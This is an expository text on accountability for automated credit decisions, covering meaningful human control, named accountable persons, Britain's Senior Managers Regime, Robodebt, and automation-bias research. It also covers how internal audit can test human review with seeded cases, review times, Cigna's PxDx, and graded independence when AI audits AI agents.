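The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. In one example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. A credit model that marks people down because their payslips have an unusual layout would fail in the same way, even if its overall error rate were low.

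The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both things. The same could happen at a lender if the developers know that the model handles seasonal income badly, but the head of lending signs for it believing that it has no such problem.

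Both conditions are hard to apply because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how reliably a system must respond, or whose reasons count when people disagree. They also accept that control does not make a system good. A lender that deliberately set its model to refuse poor neighbourhoods could satisfy both conditions. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and is too unclear to serve directly as law. Tracing is the more useful condition for an organisation because someone can check it by interviewing the person named.

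### A working rule

These arguments suggest that people should be held accountable only for errors they had the information, time and authority to prevent. Matthias's principle of control requires information and a real choice. The pilots of Flight 447 had little time to act, and the reviewer whose manager reverses every override lacks the authority to prevent errors.

Taken literally, the rule would excuse a head of lending who lacked information because they never opened the control unit's reports. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. In the same way, people should answer for errors they could not prevent if they lacked the means because of their own neglect.

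The rule should also apply only to consequences, such as a lost bonus or a dismissal, because Kiener is right that someone who did nothing wrong can still owe an explanation.

The lender can test the rule on its 400 wrong recommendations a month. Reviewers never saw 200 of them, because the estimated chance of error was below the review threshold. Whoever set the threshold answers for those 200, and at the lender that is the head of lending. The head of lending should have to explain the choice but should not be penalized for it, because reviewing the 9,000 applications below the threshold would have corrected 100 errors but overturned 176 sound recommendations. A penalty would be justified if the control unit had reported that the model was underestimating its errors for self-employed applicants and the head of lending had left the threshold unchanged.

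Reviewers checked another 100 wrong decisions and missed the errors. Under the policy, the expected miss rate is half, so a miss alone doesn't show that anyone was at fault. Suppose the control unit rereads the files and finds that 60 contained a document that exposed the mistake, but the reviewer had only half the usual time in 20 of those cases. The reviewers then answer for 40 errors, and the head of the review team answers for the 20 rushed ones. No reviewer could have found the other 40 errors from the file, so responsibility for them returns to the head of model development, who should face consequences only if better testing would have prevented them.

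Reviewers caught the last 100 errors. No applicant suffered, but the head of model development should still explain these errors, because a tired reviewer might miss similar ones next month. The reviewers also have to answer for the 16 sound recommendations they overturned, which the figure of 400 leaves out.

The lender cannot sort all its errors this way because it never learns of most wrongful refusals. If managers punish only the errors they can see, they will teach everyone to refuse loans.

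### The accountable persons

The lender writes one name beside each part of the system.

| Part | Accountable person | Errors they answer for | Supplier's share if the lender buys the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Head of credit data | Wrong, outdated or missing facts about applicants | Stating where the training data came from and what it lacks |
| Model | Head of model development | More wrong recommendations than the approved tests predicted | Faults in the model, complete test results, notice of every change |
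| Review threshold | Head of lending | Errors in applications that no reviewer sees | Accurate estimates of the chance of error |
| Single reviews | The reviewer, or the head of the review team if time or training was short | Errors the file would have revealed, and sound recommendations overturned | Showing which facts the model used |
| Monitoring | Head of the control unit | Faults that were visible in the records and went unnoticed | Warning the lender of faults found at other customers |
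| Decision to stop | Head of the control unit for one group of applicants, chief risk officer for the whole system | Errors between a credible alert and the stop | A way to stop the system without the supplier's help |

The risk committee approves several of these decisions, but it is not in the table because each member can blame the others. When the committee overrules the control unit's veto, its chair signs the statement and answers for the decision.

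The head of lending has an incentive to set a high threshold, because it saves on reviewers' wages. The control unit therefore supplies the catch rate and checks the calculation. Letting the control unit set the threshold would be worse, since it would then be judging its own choice.

Each person signs a page stating what the system does badly and which errors they answer for, so the page covers both halves of tracing. Anyone who cannot explain the system's weaknesses in conversation is not ready to accept responsibility for its errors.

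If the lender buys its system, the manager who chose it is named in the model row. The contract then serves the same purpose as Matthias's operating manual. The supplier answers to the lender when the system departs from what the contract describes, and the lender answers for using it within that description. A vague contract therefore shifts responsibility for errors to the lender, as does one that lets the supplier withhold information. At AstraZeneca, for example, staff could not get a vendor's training data. A lender that signs such a contract knows what information it won't get, and it can't send a refused applicant to the supplier for an explanation.

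### Britain's senior managers

British banks have had to name accountable individuals since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime. Regulators approve the people who hold the most senior posts. Each of these people has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together, so that no activity is left without someone accountable for it.

If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. Parliament first passed a tougher version, which required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but repealed it before it took effect. The current test is close to the amended working rule, and not knowing about a problem is no defence if a reasonable manager would have asked.

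An executive can be held personally accountable for supervising a supplier's work, even when the company is also liable. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its main IT supplier, which did much of the work. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank tested them enough.

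Regulators have fined few individuals under the regime. Managers may now take more care, or cases may be hard to prove, so the regime's record provides little evidence about whether naming people prevents failures.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when no one is responsible for an automated decision system as a whole. For four years, government software wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, while many of the officials involved could say someone else was responsible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the scheme began and why it lasted.

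By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals employers reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread these totals evenly over the period and claimed a debt wherever the average was too high, unless the recipient could show otherwise. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had no income and needed the benefit.

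Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years and involved staff as little as possible, because the predicted savings depended on it. The designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected the software to raise most debts without any response from the person concerned.

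Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which designed the scheme, told ministers in a document that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed the document on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the legal change. By 3 March, the draft cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would stay the same.

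Almost everyone at the time lacked something the working rule requires. The lawyers had the information but no authority to stop the scheme, while Cabinet, which had that authority, was relying on a false document. Frontline staff had instructions to send people back to the website. Recipients lacked the most. They had to find payslips up to five years old, though the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

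Holmes found that four outside bodies also failed to hinder the scheme: the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal services. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

The Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell intentionally misled the social services department in 2015 while officials prepared the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

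Morrison was among the four. According to the SBS report *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission had found that he failed to meet his ministerial responsibility (The New Daily, 2023). The findings are compatible because one concerns corruption and the other a minister's duty to know what he is proposing. The original rule would excuse a misled minister, while the amended rule raises the question of why he did not ask how the need for new legislation had disappeared in eleven days.

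Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would make such questions harder to avoid. Officials would have to attach legal advice to the proposals it concerns, and record why if they left unwelcome advice in draft. Agency heads could face disciplinary findings after leaving. The lender can copy all three measures by attaching objections to the proposals they concern, requiring a written reason to close an objection, and holding managers responsible for their past decisions after they change jobs.

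### Does accountability improve checking?

Naming a reviewer as accountable might make them read more carefully, or just lead them to protect themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had not flagged and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

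Results with professionals were less encouraging. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

The kind of accountability seems to matter more than the amount. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, that people think more self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, and has not revealed its own view. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who have already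 committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that having to justify the process improved people's judgements, while answering only for the outcome did not.

These studies mostly used short laboratory tasks, so they can't show whether the benefit would last through months of reviewing loan files. They do suggest that the lender should not track how many of the loans each reviewer approves go into default, because reviewers would protect themselves by refusing more applicants.

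Reviewers see four sound recommendations for every wrong one. Making them accountable therefore reduces total errors only if it raises the catch rate by more than four percentage points for every point that defensiveness adds to the false-override rate.

The lender tells its reviewers at the start that they will have to explain some of their files, chosen at random from loans granted and loans refused. A colleague who has read the file asks the reviewer what they checked and why, and does not give an opinion until the reviewer has finished. The lender does not penalize a reviewer who checked the right documents if the borrower later defaults.

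## Testing whether the unit and the policy work

The lender's control unit, interaction policy and list of accountable persons so far exist only as documents. Internal audit has to test whether they work, because the control unit can't credibly assess itself. *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for internal audit to do this. Banks' validators have mostly concentrated on the models used for capital requirements, so machine-learning credit models outside that group get little second-line checking, and internal audit has to make up for it. The paper, by five employees of the bank UniCredit, proposes tests but reports no results. It criticizes published audit methods because they often cover only legal compliance and leave out the detailed steps.

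### The order of the audit

The auditors start with the documents: the unit's mandate, the interaction policy, the register, the committee's minutes and the pages that accountable persons signed. They turn each promise into something they can check. For example, "Nobody reviews more than 20 files a day" becomes a count of files per reviewer per day. If keeping or breaking a promise would leave no trace, the auditors record that as a finding. The ICO expects organisations to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance of their tests. The auditors check that the lender did so before it saw any results, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can be set to fit them.

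They also check how long the logs are kept. De Palma and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. A lender that kept its logs for only six months could lose half a year's evidence before a yearly audit began.

The auditors then hold interviews, mainly to learn where to look. The Joint Research Centre's experiment showed that people are poor judges of how much they rely on a system. The auditors therefore ask each reviewer, with no manager in the room, to open a recent override on the screen, explain it and say what happened afterwards. They also ask the unit's analysts which problems they decided not to write up.

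The auditors then draw individual decisions at random from the full record, never from a folder the loan department has prepared. They follow each one from the application to the decision letter, and check that the unit had approved the version of the model that made the decision. They also work backwards from complaints, because a complaint can reveal a decision missing from the record.

Records cover only situations that have arisen. For the rest the auditors need live tests, such as a practice stop or a planted error.

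For each finding, the auditors record the rule, the evidence, the likely number of wrong decisions, the accountable person and a date for the repair. The unit and the loan department may correct facts in the draft but not change its conclusions, and the final report goes to the board. After the repair date, the auditors repeat the test that failed, and they do not close a finding about missed errors just because the department replies that it has updated its guidance.

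### Whether the unit changes anything

Suppose the unit raised 30 findings in its first year. Eighteen led to a change, the unit withdrew six after hearing the answer, the risk committee overruled two, and four are still open.

The auditors need to know what changed in the 18 cases out of 30, because rewording a manual counts the same as repairing the model. The lender already runs a month's 10,000 applications through each new version of the model, so the auditors can use the same method to see how many recommendations each repair altered and how many of those had been wrong. The unit has to prevent 267 wrong decisions a year to cover its cost. Repairing the misread income of self-employed applicants would prevent 40 a month, so that one repair, made halfway through the year, would nearly be enough, and the other 17 changes might be worth very little.

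A higher success rate isn't always better, because a unit whose findings all lead to changes may be raising only points that the developers have already accepted.

The time that findings stay open is easy to misreport. If the 26 closed findings took three weeks on average, the unit can truthfully report that average, which leaves out the four still open. Suppose one of those four is the income fault, open for seven months. At €60,000 a month, it has cost €420,000, more than the unit's annual budget. The auditors therefore list every open finding with its age and cost so far. They also check who closed the others, because if the loan department can close a finding by itself, the fault may not have been repaired.

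Each time the committee overrules the unit, the auditors read the signed statement and check whether the fault the unit predicted later appeared. If it did, they should tell the committee. Two cases are too few to show whether the committee is generally too lenient, but they may show that it never discussed the evidence.

These figures exclude faults that the unit missed. The auditors can count the faults that were first found through a complaint or by a reviewer or the supervisor, and check whether the unit's data already contained signs of them. They can also have a developer put a known fault into a test copy of the model and run that copy through the normal pre-launch checks. This takes a few days of the analysts' time and poses no risk to applicants, as long as nobody can put the copy into use.

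### Practising a stop

The auditors test whether the unit can stop recommendations for one group of applicants by sending the person on duty a realistic alert about self-employed applicants, preferably while the head of the unit is on holiday. Because a fast off switch is of little use if the decision to press it takes two days, they record when the alert arrived, when somebody decided to stop, when the last recommendation came out, and when a loan officer decided the first application by hand.

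The self-employed submit about 40 applications per working day. Deciding them by hand takes ten hours and costs €600, so the lender can afford to run the drill for a full day. The auditors then search for recommendations that got through despite the stop, for instance from a queue the software had filled beforehand. They also ask the loan department to try to restart the recommendations without the unit's consent, which the software should block.

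Stopping the whole system for a full day would mean deciding 500 applications by hand, which would take 125 hours of work. The lender instead stops it for an hour and lets about 60 applications wait. This tests the switch but not whether the lender has enough staff, so the auditors also ask for the names of the roughly 16 people who would do the work. If the lender has only four such people, most applicants would have to wait during a full-day stop. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the alternative must stand in while developers repair the system.

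### What the override rate hides

Managers who want one number to measure human review usually pick the override rate, because the software records it automatically. Even if the rate over a month's 1,000 reviews is exactly the 11.6% that the lender expects, reviewers could have produced it in very different ways.

| Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations overturned | Override rate | Monthly gain from review |
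|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 100 | 16 | 11.6% | €111,000 |
| 30% | 7% | 60 | 56 | 11.6% | −€9,000 |
| 11.6% | 11.6% | 23 | 93 | 11.6% | about −€119,000 |

In the last row, reviewers override decisions at random. A dashboard showing only the override rate would look the same in all three cases.

Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 12% to 6%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the files. An unusual rate is still a reason to examine the files, but the lender needs cases with known answers to learn whether its reviewers make good decisions.

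### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a case with a known right answer, placed in a reviewer's queue to measure the catch rate. To make one, the lender takes an old application from someone who repaid, changes the identifying details, and enters half the income that the bank statement shows. The system then recommends a refusal, and a reviewer who compares the entered income with the bank statement will catch the error. In other seeded cases, the system recommends a loan that the documents plainly rule out, such as one to an applicant whose employment contract ends next month.

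Over three months, the control unit places 60 such cases among roughly 3,000 real ones. The reviews take 15 hours and cost €900. Internal audit creates some of the cases so that the unit can't make the test too easy.

Suppose reviewers catch 18 of the 60, or 30%. A different 60 cases would have given a somewhat different result, so the unit calculates a 95% confidence interval. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives its two ends as

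(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate (0.30), *n* is the number of cases (60) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 20% to 43%, which rules out the assumed 50%. If reviewers really caught half of such errors, they would catch 18 or fewer out of 60 only about once in 750 tests.

Together with the override rate, the result also gives an estimate of the false-override rate. If one in five reviewed recommendations is wrong, as the model itself estimates, the override rate equals 0.2 times the catch rate plus 0.8 times the false-override rate. With an override rate of 11.6% and a catch rate of 30%, the false-override rate must then be 7%. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, it lies between about 4% and 9.5%, so the assumed 2% is wrong too. The unit has to check the model's one-in-five estimate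 separately. Measuring the false-override rate directly, to within two percentage points, would take about 625 seeded cases in which the recommendation was right.

The test does not show whether review makes or loses money. The lender gains about €69,000 a month from review at the top of the interval and loses about the same amount at the bottom. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 31.5%, just above the measured 30%. Narrowing the margin of error to about five percentage points either way would take about 320 seeded cases, or a little over a year at the present pace. Meanwhile, the lender can put the new figures into its formula, which raises the review threshold from 5.8% to 21.6%, and look for the cause of the false overrides.

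Small samples are a bigger problem when managers use them to judge individuals. If three reviewers get 20 seeded cases each and one catches six, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's detection rate runs from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to justify taking away a bonus.

They also make follow-up harder. Suppose the lender retrains its reviewers, repeats the test, and finds that they catch 24 of 60. The measured rise is 10 points, but the interval for the change runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 27. If they catch 30 of 60, the rise is probably real, though it could be as small as 3 points.

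### The ethics and limits of seeding

Seeding deceives employees about some of their work, so the lender consults their representatives before starting it and tells reviewers that the practice exists and why, but not which cases are planted. Reviewers who know about seeding may read more carefully. This would distort a one-off test, but if the lender seeds cases all year, the extra care is part of its normal review. After each test, reviewers see what they missed, which gives them some of the feedback that loan work otherwise lacks.

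The ICO lists a harsher optional exercise, "mystery shopping", which involves giving deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This could show whether reviewers stick to their own judgment, but a lender that used it often would teach them to distrust everything on the screen.

The lender also protects applicants by never altering a live application to create a test. Software removes each seeded case before anyone can send a letter, pay out money or query a credit agency, and keeps it out of the data used to train the next model. Twenty seeded cases a month take five hours of reviewers' time away from real files. This is a minor loss for a lender, but at an emergency service an invented case could delay help for someone in danger. Such a service can instead have staff decide old cases again in a separate session, though they will know it is an exercise.

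Auditors can't seed errors that leave no trace in the file, such as approving a sound-looking applicant who later defaults. The 30% therefore applies only to errors that can be found in the documents, and the rate over all errors may well be lower. Seeded applicants also can't answer the telephone unless a member of staff plays the part, so reviewers get no credit for mistakes they would have found by calling. The seeded cases have to resemble the model's real mistakes, because cruder ones would inflate the catch rate.

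### How many clean files are enough

The lender expects almost no breaches of some rules, such as the rule that the letter to the applicant must correctly state whether a person reviewed the application. If the auditors read a random sample of letters and find no errors, how large must the sample be to give good evidence that breaches are rare?

If 1% of letters were wrong, the chance that a random letter is right would be 0.99, and the chance that *n* random letters are all right would be 0.99ⁿ. The auditors want this second chance to be below 5%, which takes at least 299 letters. If they check 299 letters and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is under 1%. For any sample with no errors, three divided by the number of letters checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

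If one of the 299 letters is wrong, the auditors can't replace it with another. To reach the same conclusion, they would need a sample of 473 letters with no other errors. They should set these rules before they start, because an auditor who keeps sampling until the figures look good will eventually get figures that do.

This test does not suit the loan recommendations themselves, because about 2.2% of the recommendations that no reviewer sees are wrong, and a sample of 299 would contain six or seven errors on average. The auditors instead estimate the error rate of these recommendations and compare it with the tolerance.

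A sample with no errors can also miss a high error rate in a subgroup. Of 299 letters drawn at random, only about 24 would go to self-employed applicants. Finding no errors in those 24 shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 12%. If the auditors have reason to worry about the self-employed, they need 299 letters from that group alone.

The calculation also assumes that an auditor recognises every error. If auditors notice only half of them, 299 apparently clean files show an error rate below 2% rather than below 1%. The auditors could be tested with seeded cases too.

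### Seconds per case

Review times are easier to collect than results from seeded cases, because most software already records them. The best-known example comes from a 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Where the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

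A former Cigna doctor described signing refusals in batches of 50, with each batch taking about ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. An auditor could see the problem without timing the reviews. Even if the director did nothing else for 40 eight-hour working days, each claim would get less than ten seconds. At the lender's 15 minutes per file, reviewing the claims would have taken about 30,000 hours.

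Cigna's managers also had these numbers. The records could have revealed a lack of review, but Cigna used them to measure productivity. Every month, the medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

Cigna rejected the reporting as "biased and incomplete". It states on its website that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this review, and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all claims. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. Whether or not PxDx uses AI, it needs a control because its list of codes determines whether a patient's claim is paid.

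There is a reasonable case for signing in batches. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would add administrative expense. If the list is medically sound, a doctor's time may be better spent checking it than reviewing 300,000 claims it has been applied to. A human-AI interaction policy could openly set out this approach, and auditors would then test the list. But patients who sued Cigna allege that their insurance plans said a medical director would decide whether care was necessary.

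That difference mattered in court when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the patients' case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that it met the plans' terms because doctors operated the system. The court found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. California law also requires a licensed professional to make such refusals, and the court noted that a doctor allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds.

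At that stage a court has to take the patients' allegations as true, so the order does not establish that they are. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the existing schedule set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

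A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that none existed for three of the six patients. Those three had no evidence to the contrary and lost their claims about PxDx. An organisation that can't tell which of its decisions went through a system couldn't defend itself this way or find the people it had harmed.

Successful appeals are a weak measure of quality because they count only the errors that people contest. ProPublica reported a letter in which Representative Rodgers cited a group of refused prior authorisation requests, about 80% of which Cigna or others had reversed. Rodgers suggested that similar figures for PxDx would mean patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. If 5% appealed and 80% of them won, this would prove that 4% of the refusals were wrong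 and reveal little about the 95% that nobody contested. The lender should likewise treat the number of successful complaints as a minimum count of its wrong decisions.

Review times can also reveal that a reviewer didn't read a file, but they can't prove that one did. A reviewer can't have read a loan file in four seconds, but a file that stayed open for 15 minutes may have been open during lunch. Averages can hide short reviews, since 500 files at two minutes and 500 at 28 minutes average 15. The lender's auditors therefore time themselves reading 20 files, set a plausible minimum, count the reviews that fall below it, and read those files. If the lender punished short times automatically, reviewers would quickly learn to leave files open.

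### When AI does the auditing

An internal audit department will be tempted to let AI read the files, because an AI can read all 10,000 applications a month, while people read a few hundred. But the AI may miss the same errors as the system it checks. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents and for agents that work as auditors. They consider a conventional audit enough for a model that only scores applications for a person to decide, so at the lender the scheme applies mainly to the agent that handles the paperwork.

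| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own report |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | The operator or provider, who keeps the logs |
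| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud | A provider who invented records before signing them; later changes would show |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced the records |

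If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor gets 0 overall if a regulator appoints it (3) but it uses the audited company's own model (0) and relies on the agent's account of its work (0). Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one safeguard, so an average would overstate the assurance the audit gives.

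The case for different technology rests on a formula for two checkers missing the same error. Let *a* be the probability that one checker misses an error and *b* the probability that the other does. If the misses were independent, both would miss it with probability *ab*. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability is

**ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))**

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. If each checker misses 10% of errors, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. With no correlation, the second catches 90 of those 100, so 1% of all errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.44, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. The second checker then catches only about 50 of the 100, and with a correlation of 1 it catches none.

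The figure of 0.44 comes from a study in which nine AI judges, from seven model families, carried about as much information as two independent ones. Under a standard formula from survey sampling, *n* judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44. The judges in the study scored AI-written text and did no auditing, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer to audits indicative. Real audits could have a higher or lower correlation.

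Ordinary software provides better evidence that separate checkers fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which the paper cites, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are hard, and human auditors may find the same loan files difficult as an AI does, even though they share no software with it.

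It is also unclear how much a third or fourth AI checker would add. If some errors get past every such model, the rate at which all checkers miss an error would stay near 4.6% however many the lender used. If errors only vary in difficulty, nine checkers could bring that rate below 1%. The data on pairs fit both possibilities, so telling them apart would require testing panels of three or more.

As Ghanem and Al-Bander state, the paper's main results come from a model with chosen inputs, not from measurement. In one case, an internal audit team reads the provider's logs and uses an agent from the same model family as the agent it audits. The team's estimated chance of finding and reporting a fault that the logs could reveal is 5.9%. This is the product of an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what it finds and a 9.9% chance that the auditing agent catches a fault the audited agent missed.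 The 9.9% figure depends on a further assumption about shared failures. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

Some of the inputs look doubtful. One assumption is that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it catches, even if the audited company pays it. Auditors in Gujarat were paid this way, and their many false reports hardly support 90%, even if some were false because the auditors never took the measurements. In the model, an internal team with different technology and secure records (51.6% in the worst case) does much better than an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family (8.9%). That advantage would disappear if the internal team reported only a tenth of what it found, so the result is a poor reason to ignore who appoints and pays the auditor.

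The weakest-link rule also discards information. In the model, an audit graded 2 in all three respects scores 45.8%. That internal team scores higher, even though its overall grade is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require the auditor to publish all three grades.

They also warn that an unaltered record can still be incomplete. A company that checks published web pages had to set aside 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. An AI auditor that stops at its reading limit could pass a long loan file after seeing only half of it. Each record should therefore state whether the auditor finished reading, which cases the record covers and what it leaves out. Where anyone has measured them, the audit report should also give both the share of faults the AI auditor finds and its false alarm rate, because an auditor can catch every fault by flagging every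 file.

The lender's internal audit department checks the paperwork agent with a model from another supplier, which earns a 2 for technology. The agent's provider holds its logs, which earns a 1 for evidence. Sending a digital fingerprint of the signed logs to an outside party every day would raise this to 2 at little cost. The scheme has no exact category for an internal audit function that reports to the board, but internal teams get a 1 in the paper's examples, so the overall grade stays at 1. A named auditor signs the opinion and may refuse to.

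The auditors can check the agent's payments with a short script instead of a second AI. The script compares every payment with the sum and account in the signed contract. It has none of a language model's blind spots, but it would repeat any mistake in the contract data that it and the agent both read.
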